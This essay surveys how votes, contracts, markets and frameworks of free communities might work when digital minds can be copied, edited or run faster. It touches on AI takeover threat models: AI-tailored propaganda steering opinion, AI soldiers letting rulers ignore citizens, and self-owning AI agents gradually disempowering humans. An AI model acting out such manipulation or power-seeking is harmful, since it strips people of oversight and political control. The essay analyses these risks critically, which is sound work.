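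The ability to edit minds undermines consent. Courts uphold a labour contract partly because the worker's wishes existed before the employer made an offer. An employer who can edit those wishes can ensure that the worker agrees. Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent is therefore not a reliable safeguard, especially where one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They propose keeping earlier saved versions of a mind, which could approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. Somebody would have to protect the saved versions from tampering and decide how much authority a former self should have over a person who has sincerely changed her mind.

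Shulman and Bostrom also consider using editing to create a supermajority of digital minds that want to preserve human rights and privileges, which could protect an outnumbered humanity. They ask whether securing consent this way is objectionable, and note that people who happily teach children to respect existing institutions might balk at engineering the same respect into the children's genes.

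### Thinking speed

Suppose voters elect a president for four years, and some citizens think 1,000 times faster than the rest. A single term would feel like 4,000 years to those citizens. Shortening it to feel like four years to them would mean holding an election every 35 hours, which would leave the other citizens too little time to learn about the candidates.

A participant in *Ideas wanted* asked whether an emulation running at ten times normal speed should have ten times the votes, since it will live under the winner ten times as long. Another replied that if money buys speed, this would give more power to the rich. Separate governments for fast and slow citizens would avoid the problem only if neither group's decisions much affected the other.

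How stable institutions must be to protect people also depends on how fast events happen. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if revolutions and seizures of property happened as often in digital time as they have in human history, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in an ordinary lifetime. They conclude that human security requires extremely stable peace and social protections. A designer who accepts this has to decide what to make that stable, and risks entrenching a mistake.

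### Ability and death

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar quote the philosopher John Rawls on the conditions that make justice necessary. One is that people's abilities are similar enough that "no one among them can dominate the rest". This gives even selfish people a reason to accept fair terms. A mind able to dominate everyone else lacks that reason, though it might still accept the terms because it cares about fairness.

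Hibbard's new social contract relies entirely on minds caring about others. It would allow a mind to exceed human intelligence only if that mind valued the long-term life satisfaction of all intelligent minds. The mind would have to give unhappiness more weight than happiness and count the dead as maximally unhappy, presumably so that it couldn't improve the total by killing the miserable. The contract assumes that regulators can verify a mind's values before it becomes cleverer than they are, and that those values don't change afterwards.

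Institutions that depend on death are simpler to repair. Death ends the tenure of dictators and of judges appointed for life, passes fortunes to heirs, and limits how long a prisoner can suffer. Hanson expected backups to allow near-immortality for those who could afford it. A constitution can replace life appointments with fixed terms now, which would do little harm if nobody ever becomes immortal. The limit must also cover copies, or the same judge could return to office as one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that digital people may need a right to leave certain conditions permanently, and a ban on reloading any saved copy that objected to being reloaded.

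### Hidden intentions

Contracts, courts and secret ballots all deal with the fact that people can't read one another's minds, and it isn't clear whether minds will become easier or harder to read. Hanson thought emulations might find it harder to trust each other, because they could control their faces well enough to hide a lie. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will eventually be able to inspect the motives of both AI systems and humans.

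They describe "treaty bots", AI systems that two rivals build to enforce an agreement between them. The rivals could design one together, or the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side check it. Joint design fails if the weaker side can't spot hidden flaws, and the alternative fails if it can't build a capable enough machine. Even a perfect treaty bot helps more with keeping an agreement than with reaching one. (What agents can agree on when they read each other's code is a question for game theory.)

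Making minds readable would weaken some protections. A secret ballot protects employees because their employer can't check how they voted, and it would stop protecting them if the employer could read their minds. Better coordination would help price-fixing firms, terrorists and despots as well as people with good aims. Laws against reading minds might help, but only where somebody could detect a breach.

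### When several facts change together

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers emulations that people can copy, test and delete. It argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to die for the group's aims.

Groups of self-sacrificing emulations would have their main advantage at work. A group could save an emulation when it is fresh and focused, start a new copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take under an hour. The group could also test different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the rest. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let the self-sacrificing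 groups outbid everyone else for that hardware.

Superorganisms would also trust their own members, because they could test one saved mind exhaustively, staff a police force with copies of it, and replace each copy before its loyalties drifted. Threatening a member with death would not deter it, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or at whoever created it. In Shulman's example of a nuclear war, an attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population. Self-interested citizens would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat the deaths as routine deletions and replace the lost members.

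Shulman doubts that one country could prevent superorganisms by law, since economies might double every few weeks and a country that allowed them would soon overtake one that didn't. His argument depends on fierce competition, no world authority able to restrain it, and some people being willing to take part. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He admits that this is about your successors, and that dying for a sibling copy is harder to accept. Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly, but Shulman argues that the loyal ones would outcompete the others.

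No emulations exist to test this, but AI agents already follow part of the pattern routinely. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that agents create sub-agents to do part of a task, and that these are often destroyed afterwards. The agents would also need stable shared aims to form a superorganism.

### Designing without knowing which facts will change

A designer can begin by asking what each rule is for. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar borrow an argument from the philosopher G. A. Cohen that any principle that depends on certain facts rests on a deeper one that doesn't depend on them. The rule "one person, one vote" depends on people being countable and slow to multiply, but the principle that nobody may buy a majority does not. A constitution could state that principle today and leave the voting formula to later law. But deeper principles can conflict. Equal respect for every person favours giving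 the 1,270 new copies full votes, while the ban on buying majorities forbids it. Nobody had to rank these two principles while copying was impossible, and a designer can't work out how to rank them by learning more about the technology.

Many of the repairs also need a reliable record of which mind is which, who made it and where it runs. Divided votes, copying quotas, term limits and liability all rely on one. A designer could therefore start building the record before knowing which of these rules a future society will want. A badly built record would be dangerous, since whoever controlled it could use it to find and delete opponents, and minds much cleverer than the registrars might falsify it.

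Repairing human institutions one at a time may not go far enough. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that some of Bostrom and Shulman's proposals are too conservative and anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it doesn't fit. The objection is strongest where minds merge freely, because a right or a vote may then have no definite owner. Hanson stopped his forecast at about that point, saying it seemed particularly hard to project beyond a time when people could merge copies or split off parts of minds. For emulations that stay separate and recognisably human, much existing law could survive with amendments, provided that somebody can enforce them.

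## Could a framework of many free communities be best whatever its members want?

Designers who repair the vote, the wage and the courts one at a time assume that everybody will live under the same rules. They could instead set only a base layer of rules that stop groups from attacking one another or trapping their members. Some defenders of this approach think we can specify a nearly ideal arrangement now, while knowing very little about the agents who will live in it, because any better arrangement could develop within it.

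### Worlds that anyone may leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the classic case for such a framework in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He started from a thought experiment, which Bader reconstructs in *The framework for utopia*. In it, you can create any world you like, inhabitants included, just by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so each can stay in your world or imagine another and move there. You may not stipulate that everyone in your world loves it. Nozick called a world stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe is stable.

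In Nozick's thought experiment, if you imagine a world in which you rule everybody for your own benefit, your subjects can imagine the same world without you and go there. A world therefore lasts only if it suits all its members. Because people value different things, or weigh the same things differently, many different worlds can be stable and none is best for everyone. Nozick took this as a reason to prefer the framework to any one community.

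In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds, and a minimal state keeps the peace between them. The state protects people against force, theft and fraud and does little else. A community needn't be libertarian, and may ban books or make its members share all their income. The difference that matters is whether people can leave. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Nozick calls a community an "association" if people can leave whenever they want, and an "east-berlin" if it forbids some of its inhabitants to go.

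Nozick also distinguished two ways of finding a good society. A design device builds one from a plan, while a filter device takes many candidates and removes the bad ones. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes him as preferring the filter because human institutions and relationships are so complex that nobody is likely to plan an ideal pattern successfully, even if one exists. He asked readers to imagine cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether their own plans were any less comic. Leitl made a similar complaint about Finney's question, but he concluded that people should concentrate on the present, whereas Nozick thought our ignorance supported a particular design.

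The members filter the communities, because one that nobody wants to live in will empty. Nozick thought this better than applying fixed criteria, since people can often recognise an exception to a principle that they couldn't have listed beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he noted that about six per cent of Israeli adults in the 1970s had chosen to live in a kibbutz, and took this as a guide to how many people would choose socialism if they had an attractive alternative. But most of the others had grown up outside a kibbutz, so the figure also reflects habit and the trouble of moving.

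The framework cannot satisfy every kind of want. Bader shows that it can in principle give everyone the community they would most like to belong to, but people's wishes about other communities often conflict. Someone who wants slavery abolished everywhere and someone who wants to keep slaves can't both get their way, however far apart they live. Nozick would let people who want to impose one way of life on the whole world practise it at home, but would stop them from conquering anyone. This rule is sensible, but it makes the framework neutral only about how people want to live themselves, and many of our strongest moral convictions are about how others live.

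### Goertzel's sketch of a proof

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought it might be possible to prove that a framework like this is the best form of government. In *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?*, Goertzel (2010) revived a plan he had written at 19. His "meta-society" consists of many small city-states, each free to do as it likes on its own land. Any group that wants to found another joins a queue, and a computer program allocates land as it becomes free. A city-state that loses too many people may have to give up its land. A central government enforces rules against imprisoning residents and invading or robbing other city-states. It also protects the environment, and pays for its police with a low tax.

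Goertzel took his inspiration from AIXI, a theoretical design for an intelligent machine by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In Goertzel's informal description, AIXI searches all possible programs at every step and finds those most likely to achieve its goal, given what it knows. It then uses the shortest of them to choose its next action. Hutter proved that a formal version is, in a mathematical sense, maximally intelligent. Nobody can build it because it needs infinite computing power, but it sets a standard that real machines might approach as they get more resources. Goertzel hoped the meta-society could be a similar standard for governments, with unlimited land in place of unlimited computing power.

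He left the argument informal and admitted that it had plenty of loopholes. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. Land and other resources are so plentiful that no community has reason to take or spoil what another has, and there are a great many people.
2. Every agent keeps to the ground rules, or the centre can make it do so.
3. If some social order X would be much better than the meta-society, people will come to realise it.
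4. People who realise this can build X inside the framework, in one community or in several that cooperate.
5. They will do so before long.

If another order were much better, the meta-society would therefore soon come to resemble it, so no order can remain more than slightly better than the meta-society for long. For example, if American-style capitalist democracy turned out to be best, several city-states could set it up together.

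The comparison with AIXI is inexact in two ways. First, AIXI has a single goal that defines "better", whereas a reader of Goertzel's essay pointed out that the Taliban and feminists have different goals. Goertzel replied that the meta-society is near-optimal for any given goal, which makes sense if each group can pursue its own goal without needing anything from the others. Second, AIXI calculates which option is better before it acts, but people often have to live in a bad community to find out that it is bad. Many of them may therefore spend a large part of their lives in bad communities, even if the search succeeds.

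### Orders that need everyone

Premise 4 fails whenever X works only if nearly all the communities take part. Suppose 100 communities can each contribute to something that benefits them all, such as a watch for dangerous asteroids. A contribution costs its giver 1 and yields 0.05 to every community, including the giver. If all contribute, each receives 5 and pays 1, so each gains 4. But whatever the others do, a community that contributes pays 1 for an extra 0.05, so it ends up 0.95 worse off than if it had kept its money. It is therefore an equilibrium for no community to contribute, even though every community would prefer that they all did.

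| Communities that contribute | Net gain of each contributor | Gain of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 2 | 3 |
| 99 | 3.95 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 4 | (none left) |

Here everyone can see that X is a rule that makes all 100 communities pay, but nobody can build that rule inside one community. A voluntary league benefits its members once it has more than 20 of them, but outsiders benefit more, and a community that leaves a league of 60 raises its own gain from 2 to 2.95. An agreement that takes effect only if all 100 sign would remove this temptation, since refusing would leave everybody with nothing. But any one community could then demand concessions from the other 99 in return for signing, and a single community that didn't care about asteroids could block the agreement.

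Restraint can work the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of 100 communities has an independent 1 per cent chance per century of building something that destroys them all. The chance that everyone survives the century is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. A community that bans the dangerous work at home raises this by less than half a percentage point, and its members can't escape the danger by moving.

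Goertzel would presumably give this job to the centre, as he did with pollution. His centre needs a tax for policing, for example, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people who refuse to pay for protection still enjoy the lower crime that their neighbours pay for. But somebody must then decide in advance which contributions and which kinds of restraint to make compulsory. A meta-society with one more compulsory rule might be much better than one without it, and the proof can't be used to identify such rules.

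### Would people notice something better?

Premise 3 assumes that members can judge the alternatives for themselves. Bader points out that Nozick's test of stability depends only on what members want now, not on how they came to want it. A community passes if it brainwashes its members into contentment, or if it kills everyone who is dissatisfied so that only the contented remain. Members may also wrongly believe that a community they would prefer is bound to collapse. To exclude such cases, a designer needs an account of people's rights, which the framework doesn't supply.

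Minds that can be edited or made to order pose a harder problem for the framework than human beings, who are difficult to brainwash and sometimes recover. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, suggests that states could eventually manufacture members whose values already fit, so that nobody would want to leave and no guards would be needed. To outsiders, such a state would look very successful.

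Goertzel also relied on editing minds, though he was thinking of willing subjects. He told a reader that agents who are happy only when they have more than everybody else could modify themselves to be content. Eight months earlier, in *How Should Society Be Structured?*, Goertzel (2010) had suggested that if people still fought once scarcity was virtually gone, the only solution would be to change the human brain. This might well bring peace. But if people were edited to be satisfied, their satisfaction would be poor evidence that their society is good, just as a worker's consent is poor evidence that a contract is fair if the worker was edited to give it.

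Even people who notice something better may stay where they are, contrary to premise 5, perhaps because moving is too hard or because each is waiting for others to go first. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Scott Alexander (2014) considers it a serious problem that people may not use their right to leave. He notes that the United States has fifty states with quite different laws, and that moving between them takes little more than a car and a rented room, but hardly anybody does it for political reasons.

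Goertzel thought people would move to communities whose laws suited them if moving took almost no money or effort. For an emulation, moving might be as easy as sending a file, so the difficulty of moving is a weaker objection for software minds than for us. But they would still leave friends and work behind, and their old community might keep a copy. An emulation could then escape while the copy, with the same memories and the same wish to leave, remained a prisoner.

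### What happens when communities grow?

One of Goertzel's readers thought dividing the land would eventually lead to war, because every society would keep growing, however much land and wealth it started with. Goertzel had partly answered this in his earlier essay, where he wrote that there is a limit to how much an individual human can consume "and still remain human". But transhuman agents may not remain human, and a limit on what each individual consumes doesn't limit the number of individuals.

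Suppose technology gives a society a million times the resources it now uses, and its population of digital minds doubles every year. It will use up the surplus in 20 years, since 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. Settling space only postpones the problem. If nothing travels faster than light, the volume the society can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling at a steady rate eventually outgrows that.

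Goertzel's land rules would make this worse. The centre grants land to groups that ask for it and may take land from city-states that shrink, so a city-state could protect its claim by copying its citizens. A rule that counted a person's copies as one person, or limited their number, would be as hard to enforce here as in an election. Abundance can last only if something limits the population, and any limit will eventually fail unless it binds every community.

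### Who makes the powerful obey?

Goertzel wrote mostly about people, but he said the same reasoning applies to any intelligent agents if they are roughly equal in power and intelligence, or if any "super-powerful agents" have the will to obey the central government. Nozick's thought experiment similarly assumes that every inhabitant has the same power to create new worlds and that no tyrant can take it away.

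This is a large assumption when some of the agents may resemble Finney's ingenious tax evader. Goertzel accepted that if superhuman AI arrives, his argument works only if the AI chooses to respect the meta-society. He added that a benevolent AI could serve as the central government, much like the Sysop, Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence that enforces a base layer. An enforcer stronger than everyone else could make them obey, but nobody could correct it if its makers had got its goals slightly wrong.

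Competition doesn't keep the centre in check either, because people can leave a bad community but not the framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick's minimal state is a monopoly, with no competitors to keep its prices low or its services good, and that he mentions no constitutional limits on it. Since only one framework can cover everyone at a time, members can't compare it with others and reject it. Its rules therefore have to be planned, and Nozick's example of the cavemen was meant to make us doubt planning.

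Nozick can reasonably reply that a few rules are much easier to get right than a whole society. Cavemen could have worked out that nobody should kill or imprison the people in the next valley, and that rule would still be good today. The reply weakens as the centre takes on taxes, pollution, dangerous research and limits on copying.

### Exit, children and closed communities

In the comments below his essay, Goertzel answered a question about whether women should have to live under fundamentalist rules that forbid them to work or show their faces. He said such societies could exist so long as people were free to leave. He then raised a worse case himself, a society that molests and tortures its children and teaches them that they will burn in hell if they go. The pure meta-society would not interfere. Goertzel would not accept this, so he would have the centre set some very weak standards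 against cruelty. It would step in where cruelty prevents children, or others without "full power of rational decision", from realising that they could leave.

He argued that this exception barely weakens the proof, because a meta-society with restrictions is still near-optimal for any goal compatible with them. But this claim is weaker than the original. It covers fewer goals as the centre adds restrictions, and some members will have the excluded goals.

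It is also hard to know who counts as a child. A human child takes many years to raise and often rejects what her parents taught her. A community of transhuman agents might make a fully capable mind in an afternoon, already firmly attached to the community. Such a mind could reason as well as anyone, so Goertzel's exception might not protect it, even though it had no more say in its values than a child has.

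Goertzel had no solution for closed communities. He considered requiring every city-state to give its people free access to outside media, but decided this would impose too much on the city-states. He thought the right to leave would generally let people find out about the world, but admitted that a city-state might keep all news out and cancel the citizenship of anyone who crossed the border to look. For people with nowhere else to go, he suggested that the centre could run some city-states.

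Contracts to stay in a community raise a further difficulty. Nozick would let people make them and let communities enforce them. Bader notes that this conflicts with the argument for the framework, which requires that people can leave once they no longer want to be there. A promise to stay for life lasts perhaps sixty years for a human being but might never end for an emulation with good backups.

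### Alexander's Archipelago

Alexander described a similar society in much more detail. He imagined a wizard who reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a free ship to any group of like-minded friends large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians found one community, radical capitalists another, and people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts lying about. The wizard then sets up a central government, UniGov, with a list of tasks:

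- It commands a common army, which defeats anyone who invades a neighbour.
- It stops communities from harming others through pollution such as carbon emissions.
- It forbids communities to send media or technology to others that don't want them.
- It transports anyone who wants to leave to another community free of charge, and destroys any city that tries to keep people by force.
- It enforces strict laws on raising children, and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities and how to reach them.
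- It taxes people who use a high-tax community's schools for their children and then move away to avoid paying for them.

Alexander said that UniGov does "very very little" apart from its work with children and taxes. But these exceptions are large, and he needed them because the simpler framework failed in ways he could foresee. Two of the rules also conflict, since a community may shut out all foreign ideas, yet UniGov's own teacher brings some to its children. The arrangement therefore depends on the teacher's class being neutral. Goertzel had declined to impose anything similar, remarking that "One person's education is another person's brainwashing".

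Alexander saw the Archipelago as a pure case to compare real societies with, not as a practical plan, because the real world has no wizard and no empty frontier. He thought we could still move a little in its direction by letting people form unusual communities without harassing them, especially on the internet, where people can easily change who they associate with.

### Gardens, walls and the world outside

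It may be possible to design part of a framework in advance, even if nobody can design the whole. Hanson (2020), in *Utopia’s Garden, World, and Wall*, imagines people living in the human quarter of a vast alien city. The quarter is too small to support itself, so its residents must trade and work with neighbours they can't fully understand or trust. He divides the problems of any utopia into three parts. The garden is its inner life, the world is the larger society in which it must coordinate with others, and the wall is its members' rules for dealing with outsiders.

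Hanson thinks one can say little in general about gardens, because they depend on obscure details of the residents. He finds walls more promising. A community that fitted its dealings to each outsider's culture would need different rules for every neighbour, so very different utopias may want similar walls. His example is paying outside experts by results, which doesn't require a community to judge their expertise or share their values. When he asked his Twitter followers which of these problems, or founding a utopia, interested them most, the fewest chose walls.

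This is a good way to find rules that depend less on what transhuman agents turn out to be like, but it assumes that buyers can recognise a good result. A patient can tell whether her pain has gone, but perhaps not whether a much cleverer doctor has left her dependent on further treatment. Good walls also don't help with the asteroid watch, which Hanson's scheme assigns to the whole world.

Ramsahoye builds on Hanson's division to ask how a framework of free communities could go wrong after AGI. Integrity, in this scheme, is how well a community passes on its own culture, and permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Combining high and low values of each gives four futures, only one of which Ramsahoye wants:

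| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Communities keep their cultures** | Enclosure: each community is sealed, and people can't leave bad ones | Meta-utopia: communities stay distinct, and people and ideas move between them |
| **Communities lose their cultures** | Collapse: no community has a living culture, and none can revive the others | Takeover: one culture spreads everywhere and replaces the rest |

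A takeover could happen through persuasion as well as force. Ramsahoye suggests that AI systems could tailor propaganda to each person's weaknesses, or steer people's opinions so gradually that the opinions feel freely chosen. Or one appealing vision of a good life could win everyone over, and the world would lose whatever was valuable in the alternatives. The framework could also fail by lasting too long. If bad communities persisted for ever beside good ones and nothing favoured the better ones, the world would stay diverse but make no moral progress.

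The typology rests on definitions and historical examples, and Ramsahoye does not model how fast a society would move between the four futures or which is most likely. Its most useful part is what Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote that section of the article, calls the symmetry problem. The obvious defences against a takeover, closing borders and filtering what members see and hear, also trap members, silence dissent and keep out any evidence that life is better elsewhere. Reopening the borders brings back the danger of takeover.

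Ramsahoye proposes making defence against hostile ideas reliably stronger than attack, so that borders can stay open. If attack proves stronger, Ramsahoye says, the framework would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them, which is much harsher than Nozick, who was willing to tolerate them at home.

Aggarwal thinks a middle course can work only if the defences can be selective, and regards that as an open empirical question. A selective filter has to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. If the persuaders are much cleverer than the members, the members will probably need a machine as clever as the persuaders to do this for them, and that machine would decide which arguments for leaving they hear.

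## Could markets and democracy serve indefinitely?

Nozick's and Goertzel's frameworks both need a central government that nobody can leave. Democracies restrain such a government by letting people vote it out. In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that markets and elected government are the best way to run society, even in a far future with very capable AI, explosive growth and settlements across space. They imagine a civilisation of many planets where biological and digital agents trade and belong to nested federations. The wider a federation is, the fewer rules it imposes.

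They ask which institutions are most likely to lead to good results, without claiming to know what such a society should aim for. They take the standard arguments for markets and democracy one at a time, identify the conditions each depends on, and ask whether technology will change those conditions.

This method has a precedent on the Extropians list. Hanson (2000) told Finney in *Some thoughts on Politics* that trends and analogies work well when little changes, but that after very large changes "only the most abstract and general theory remains a reliable guide". He therefore preferred standard economics to libertarian principles, which he thought relied too much on physical property and separate, independent humans. Greg Burch similarly told Leitl that October, in *Liberal democracy in a transhuman world*, that people can and should already consider how agents of very different abilities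 ought to interact.

### Would markets still work?

One standard argument for markets is that prices bring together knowledge scattered among millions of people. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could help a central planner process such knowledge, but the planner must first obtain it. A shopper may not know how much she would give up for a better coat until she sees the prices. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they suggest that the information may not exist until she chooses. This is a good argument about human shoppers, but it is weaker for emulations, because a planner could offer the same choices to a copy of the shopper.

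Another argument rests on two theorems of welfare economics. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A government can also reach any such outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Goldstein and Salib conclude that even a superintelligent planner could improve on an ideal market only by costing less to run. But a planner should be compared with real markets, so the argument depends on how badly those markets will fail.

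| Market failure | What goes wrong | Goldstein and Salib's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few owners restrict supply and raise prices | Trade, substitutes and competition law will erode early monopolies, including in space |
| Externalities | Prices leave out harms and benefits to third parties | AI may make these easier to measure, and so to tax or subsidise |
| Transaction costs | Some worthwhile deals cost too much to arrange | AI will make it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts |
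| Short horizons | Owners neglect what happens after they die | People who expect to live for millennia will care about distant results |

Their argument about externalities is the least convincing. They argue that harmful side effects are almost always local, like the risk of a car crash, while the ones that reach everybody are mostly good, like scientific discoveries. But an engineered plague would not be local, and later in the paper they cite Bostrom's hypothesis that new technology may put devastating weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, to argue that leaders would then have reason to fear the public. If that hypothesis is true, some externalities could kill everyone, and taxing them afterwards would not help.

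Markets also reward invention, but this advantage would disappear if discoveries ran out. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have suggested that trade might end too. If two civilisations each want as much matter as possible, value every extra tonne equally and don't care when they get it, then one can gain only if the other loses. Goldstein and Salib reply that the two could still specialise, with one working on propulsion and the other on computing. More of the cosmos moves out of reach every year, so faster progress would let both reach more matter. This reply is sound as long as neither civilisation can take the other's share.

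### Would voters still control their governments?

The oldest mathematical argument for democracy is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two options, a majority of three voters is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98 per cent. Goldstein and Salib concede that this advantage of majorities will matter less once individuals can make very accurate predictions. The theorem also does not apply if the voters all consult the same AI adviser, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

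Goldstein and Salib have more confidence in selectorate theory, which explains public spending by asking whose support a leader needs. Suppose a leader can spend $1 million on a road worth $5 to every resident. An autocrat who depends on 100 officers can give each one $10,000 instead. A president who depends on 500,000 voters could give them only $2 each, so even a selfish president builds the road. They see no obvious reason why this would change in a larger or richer society.

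But selectorate theory takes the size of the leader's coalition as given. On Forethought's podcast, in an episode named after their paper, *Liberalism Forever*, the two discussed how AGI could make autocracy more competitive. Loyal AI officials and soldiers could remove a ruler's need for any human coalition. The theory would then predict that the public gets very little.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that when revolution threatens, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because the vote is hard to take back. This reason for democracy disappears if surveillance and AI soldiers make revolution impossible. Goldstein and Salib reply that citizens may get more powerful weapons too, and that AI agents may have goals of their own and want a share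 of the tax revenue. Neither possibility is very reassuring for humans, because a world where any citizen can threaten the state is very dangerous, and a ruler who fears the AI agents has a reason to bargain with them, not with unemployed people.

Goldstein and Salib's argument from error correction is better. Voters who notice that things are going badly can remove the government without bloodshed, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to become more valuable, since people will be less certain which policies are good, and a dictator who never ages could keep bad ones in place for centuries. But voters can't correct a mistake that kills them or one that they can't recognise.

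Goldstein and Salib also expect a greater variety of minds to bring more disagreement, which makes elections, legislatures and minority rights more useful for reaching compromises. They hope that public debate will also improve people's values. MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral truths they would rather not act on. Goldstein and Salib answer that people who want to win others over have to join the debate, where they may meet a better argument. This answer works only if open discussion favours true ideas over catchy ones, and very persuasive machines could make that less likely. The rest of their case doesn't need moral progress, because they mostly judge a society by how well it satisfies preferences. By that standard, a market does well even if its customers' preferences are cruel or somebody has engineered them.

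### Do institutions need the people they serve?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply Duvenaud's argument about property much more widely. They think economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because these systems need people to function. People visibly influence them by voting and shopping. But states have also needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a tyrant needs police officers, who may refuse an order. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

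On their account, AI could end that dependence even if no machine rebelled. Firms that keep people in charge would lose business to firms that don't, and states would face similar pressure from rivals. Governments could tax the profits of AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely for their living on a government that no longer depended on their work.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the comparison and concludes that governments must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty goes too far, since Gulf monarchies have often given their citizens comfortable lives but little political power. In an interview with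 Forethought, the economist Sam Hammond discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity, although most of its residents are foreign workers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that citizens would lose influence than that they would become poor.

Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison. They note that Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the idea of the rentier state, restricted it to states that live on rent from abroad, which only a few people are needed to collect. They argue that if citizens own the AI companies, the government still depends on them, since they could refuse to pay taxes or shut down production. If a single company owns all the AI, voters can elect a leader who will take it over. Norway has a responsive government despite its great oil wealth. Redistribution would also keep ordinary people as the economy's main customers, so firms would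 continue to make what those people want.

This reply shows that a government's source of revenue doesn't determine how it behaves. But it assumes that owners can defy the state in one case and that voters can overrule an owner in the other, and whoever commands an automated army could prevent both. Norway is also a weak test, because Norwegians governed themselves before they found oil and still staff the army, the civil service and most of the economy.

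Pensioners are better evidence for the liberal side. They produce little, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. One could object that pensions also survive because workers expect to grow old and because the officials who would have to stop the payments have parents of their own. These reasons may not hold in a country where almost everyone is retired and machines run the police, and no such country has existed yet.

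In reply to the same worry, Arbel and colleagues say that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to keep voting, but they fear that AI systems will advise politicians, draft laws and carry them out, and that neither citizens nor politicians will be able to understand what is done on their behalf.

### Owners overtaken by new wealth

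If people can't rely on being needed, they might hope to live on what they own. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital is not enough to keep power when technology drives rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, made the same comparison in his 80,000 Hours interview. The aristocrats had political connections and could see what was happening, but they mostly didn't share in the new wealth. Much of it came from factories and railways, which rewarded different skills from collecting farm rents.

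Owners can become richer while losing power. Suppose humans own everything today and the economy doubles every year, but human wealth grows by only 90 per cent a year because the rest of the growth goes to AI agents that own themselves. After 14 years, humans would be about 8,000 times richer but would own slightly less than half of the economy. After 45 years, they would own about a tenth. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live.

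A relative decline need not be a disaster. Few descendants of those aristocrats would give up modern medicine to get their ancestors' estates back. People could also ask AI advisers to find the new investments the landowners missed. Or a government could redistribute wealth. In this example, an annual tax of about 5 per cent on the AI agents' wealth would hold the human share at half, but this again requires a government willing to act for people it doesn't need.

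Goldstein and Salib use similar history to reassure writers who fear that whoever first seizes the resources of space will dominate for ever. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, they answer, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Over time, markets move resources to whoever can use them best. If AI agents can use them best, the process that breaks up monopolies will also move wealth away from humans. The liberal case for human security therefore depends much more on elections than on markets.

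### New layers over old ones

Hanson predicted in 2000 that new political systems would grow up around the old ones, in which case nobody may need to redesign democracy. In his reply to Finney in *Liberal democracy in a transhuman world*, he described how this might work, with "meat humans" remaining the only voters while companies in which AI systems and uploads deal with one another gain more and more autonomy. He also suggested giving votes in proportion to wealth, as one house of the Swedish parliament once did, so humans would lose political power if their share of wealth fell. His third proposal was futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies.

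Hanson thought that if such companies came to drive the economy, the slower democracy of biological humans "would wisely back off". Kulveit and colleagues would call the same event disempowerment. Kings survived the growth of elected government, but mostly as figureheads, and some fought it. England's Parliament had to win a civil war and execute Charles I before his successors accepted limits on their power. Hanson's pattern gives good reason to expect that people will still hold elections in a transhuman society, but much less reason to expect that those elections will decide anything important.

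### Do liberal societies correct themselves in time?

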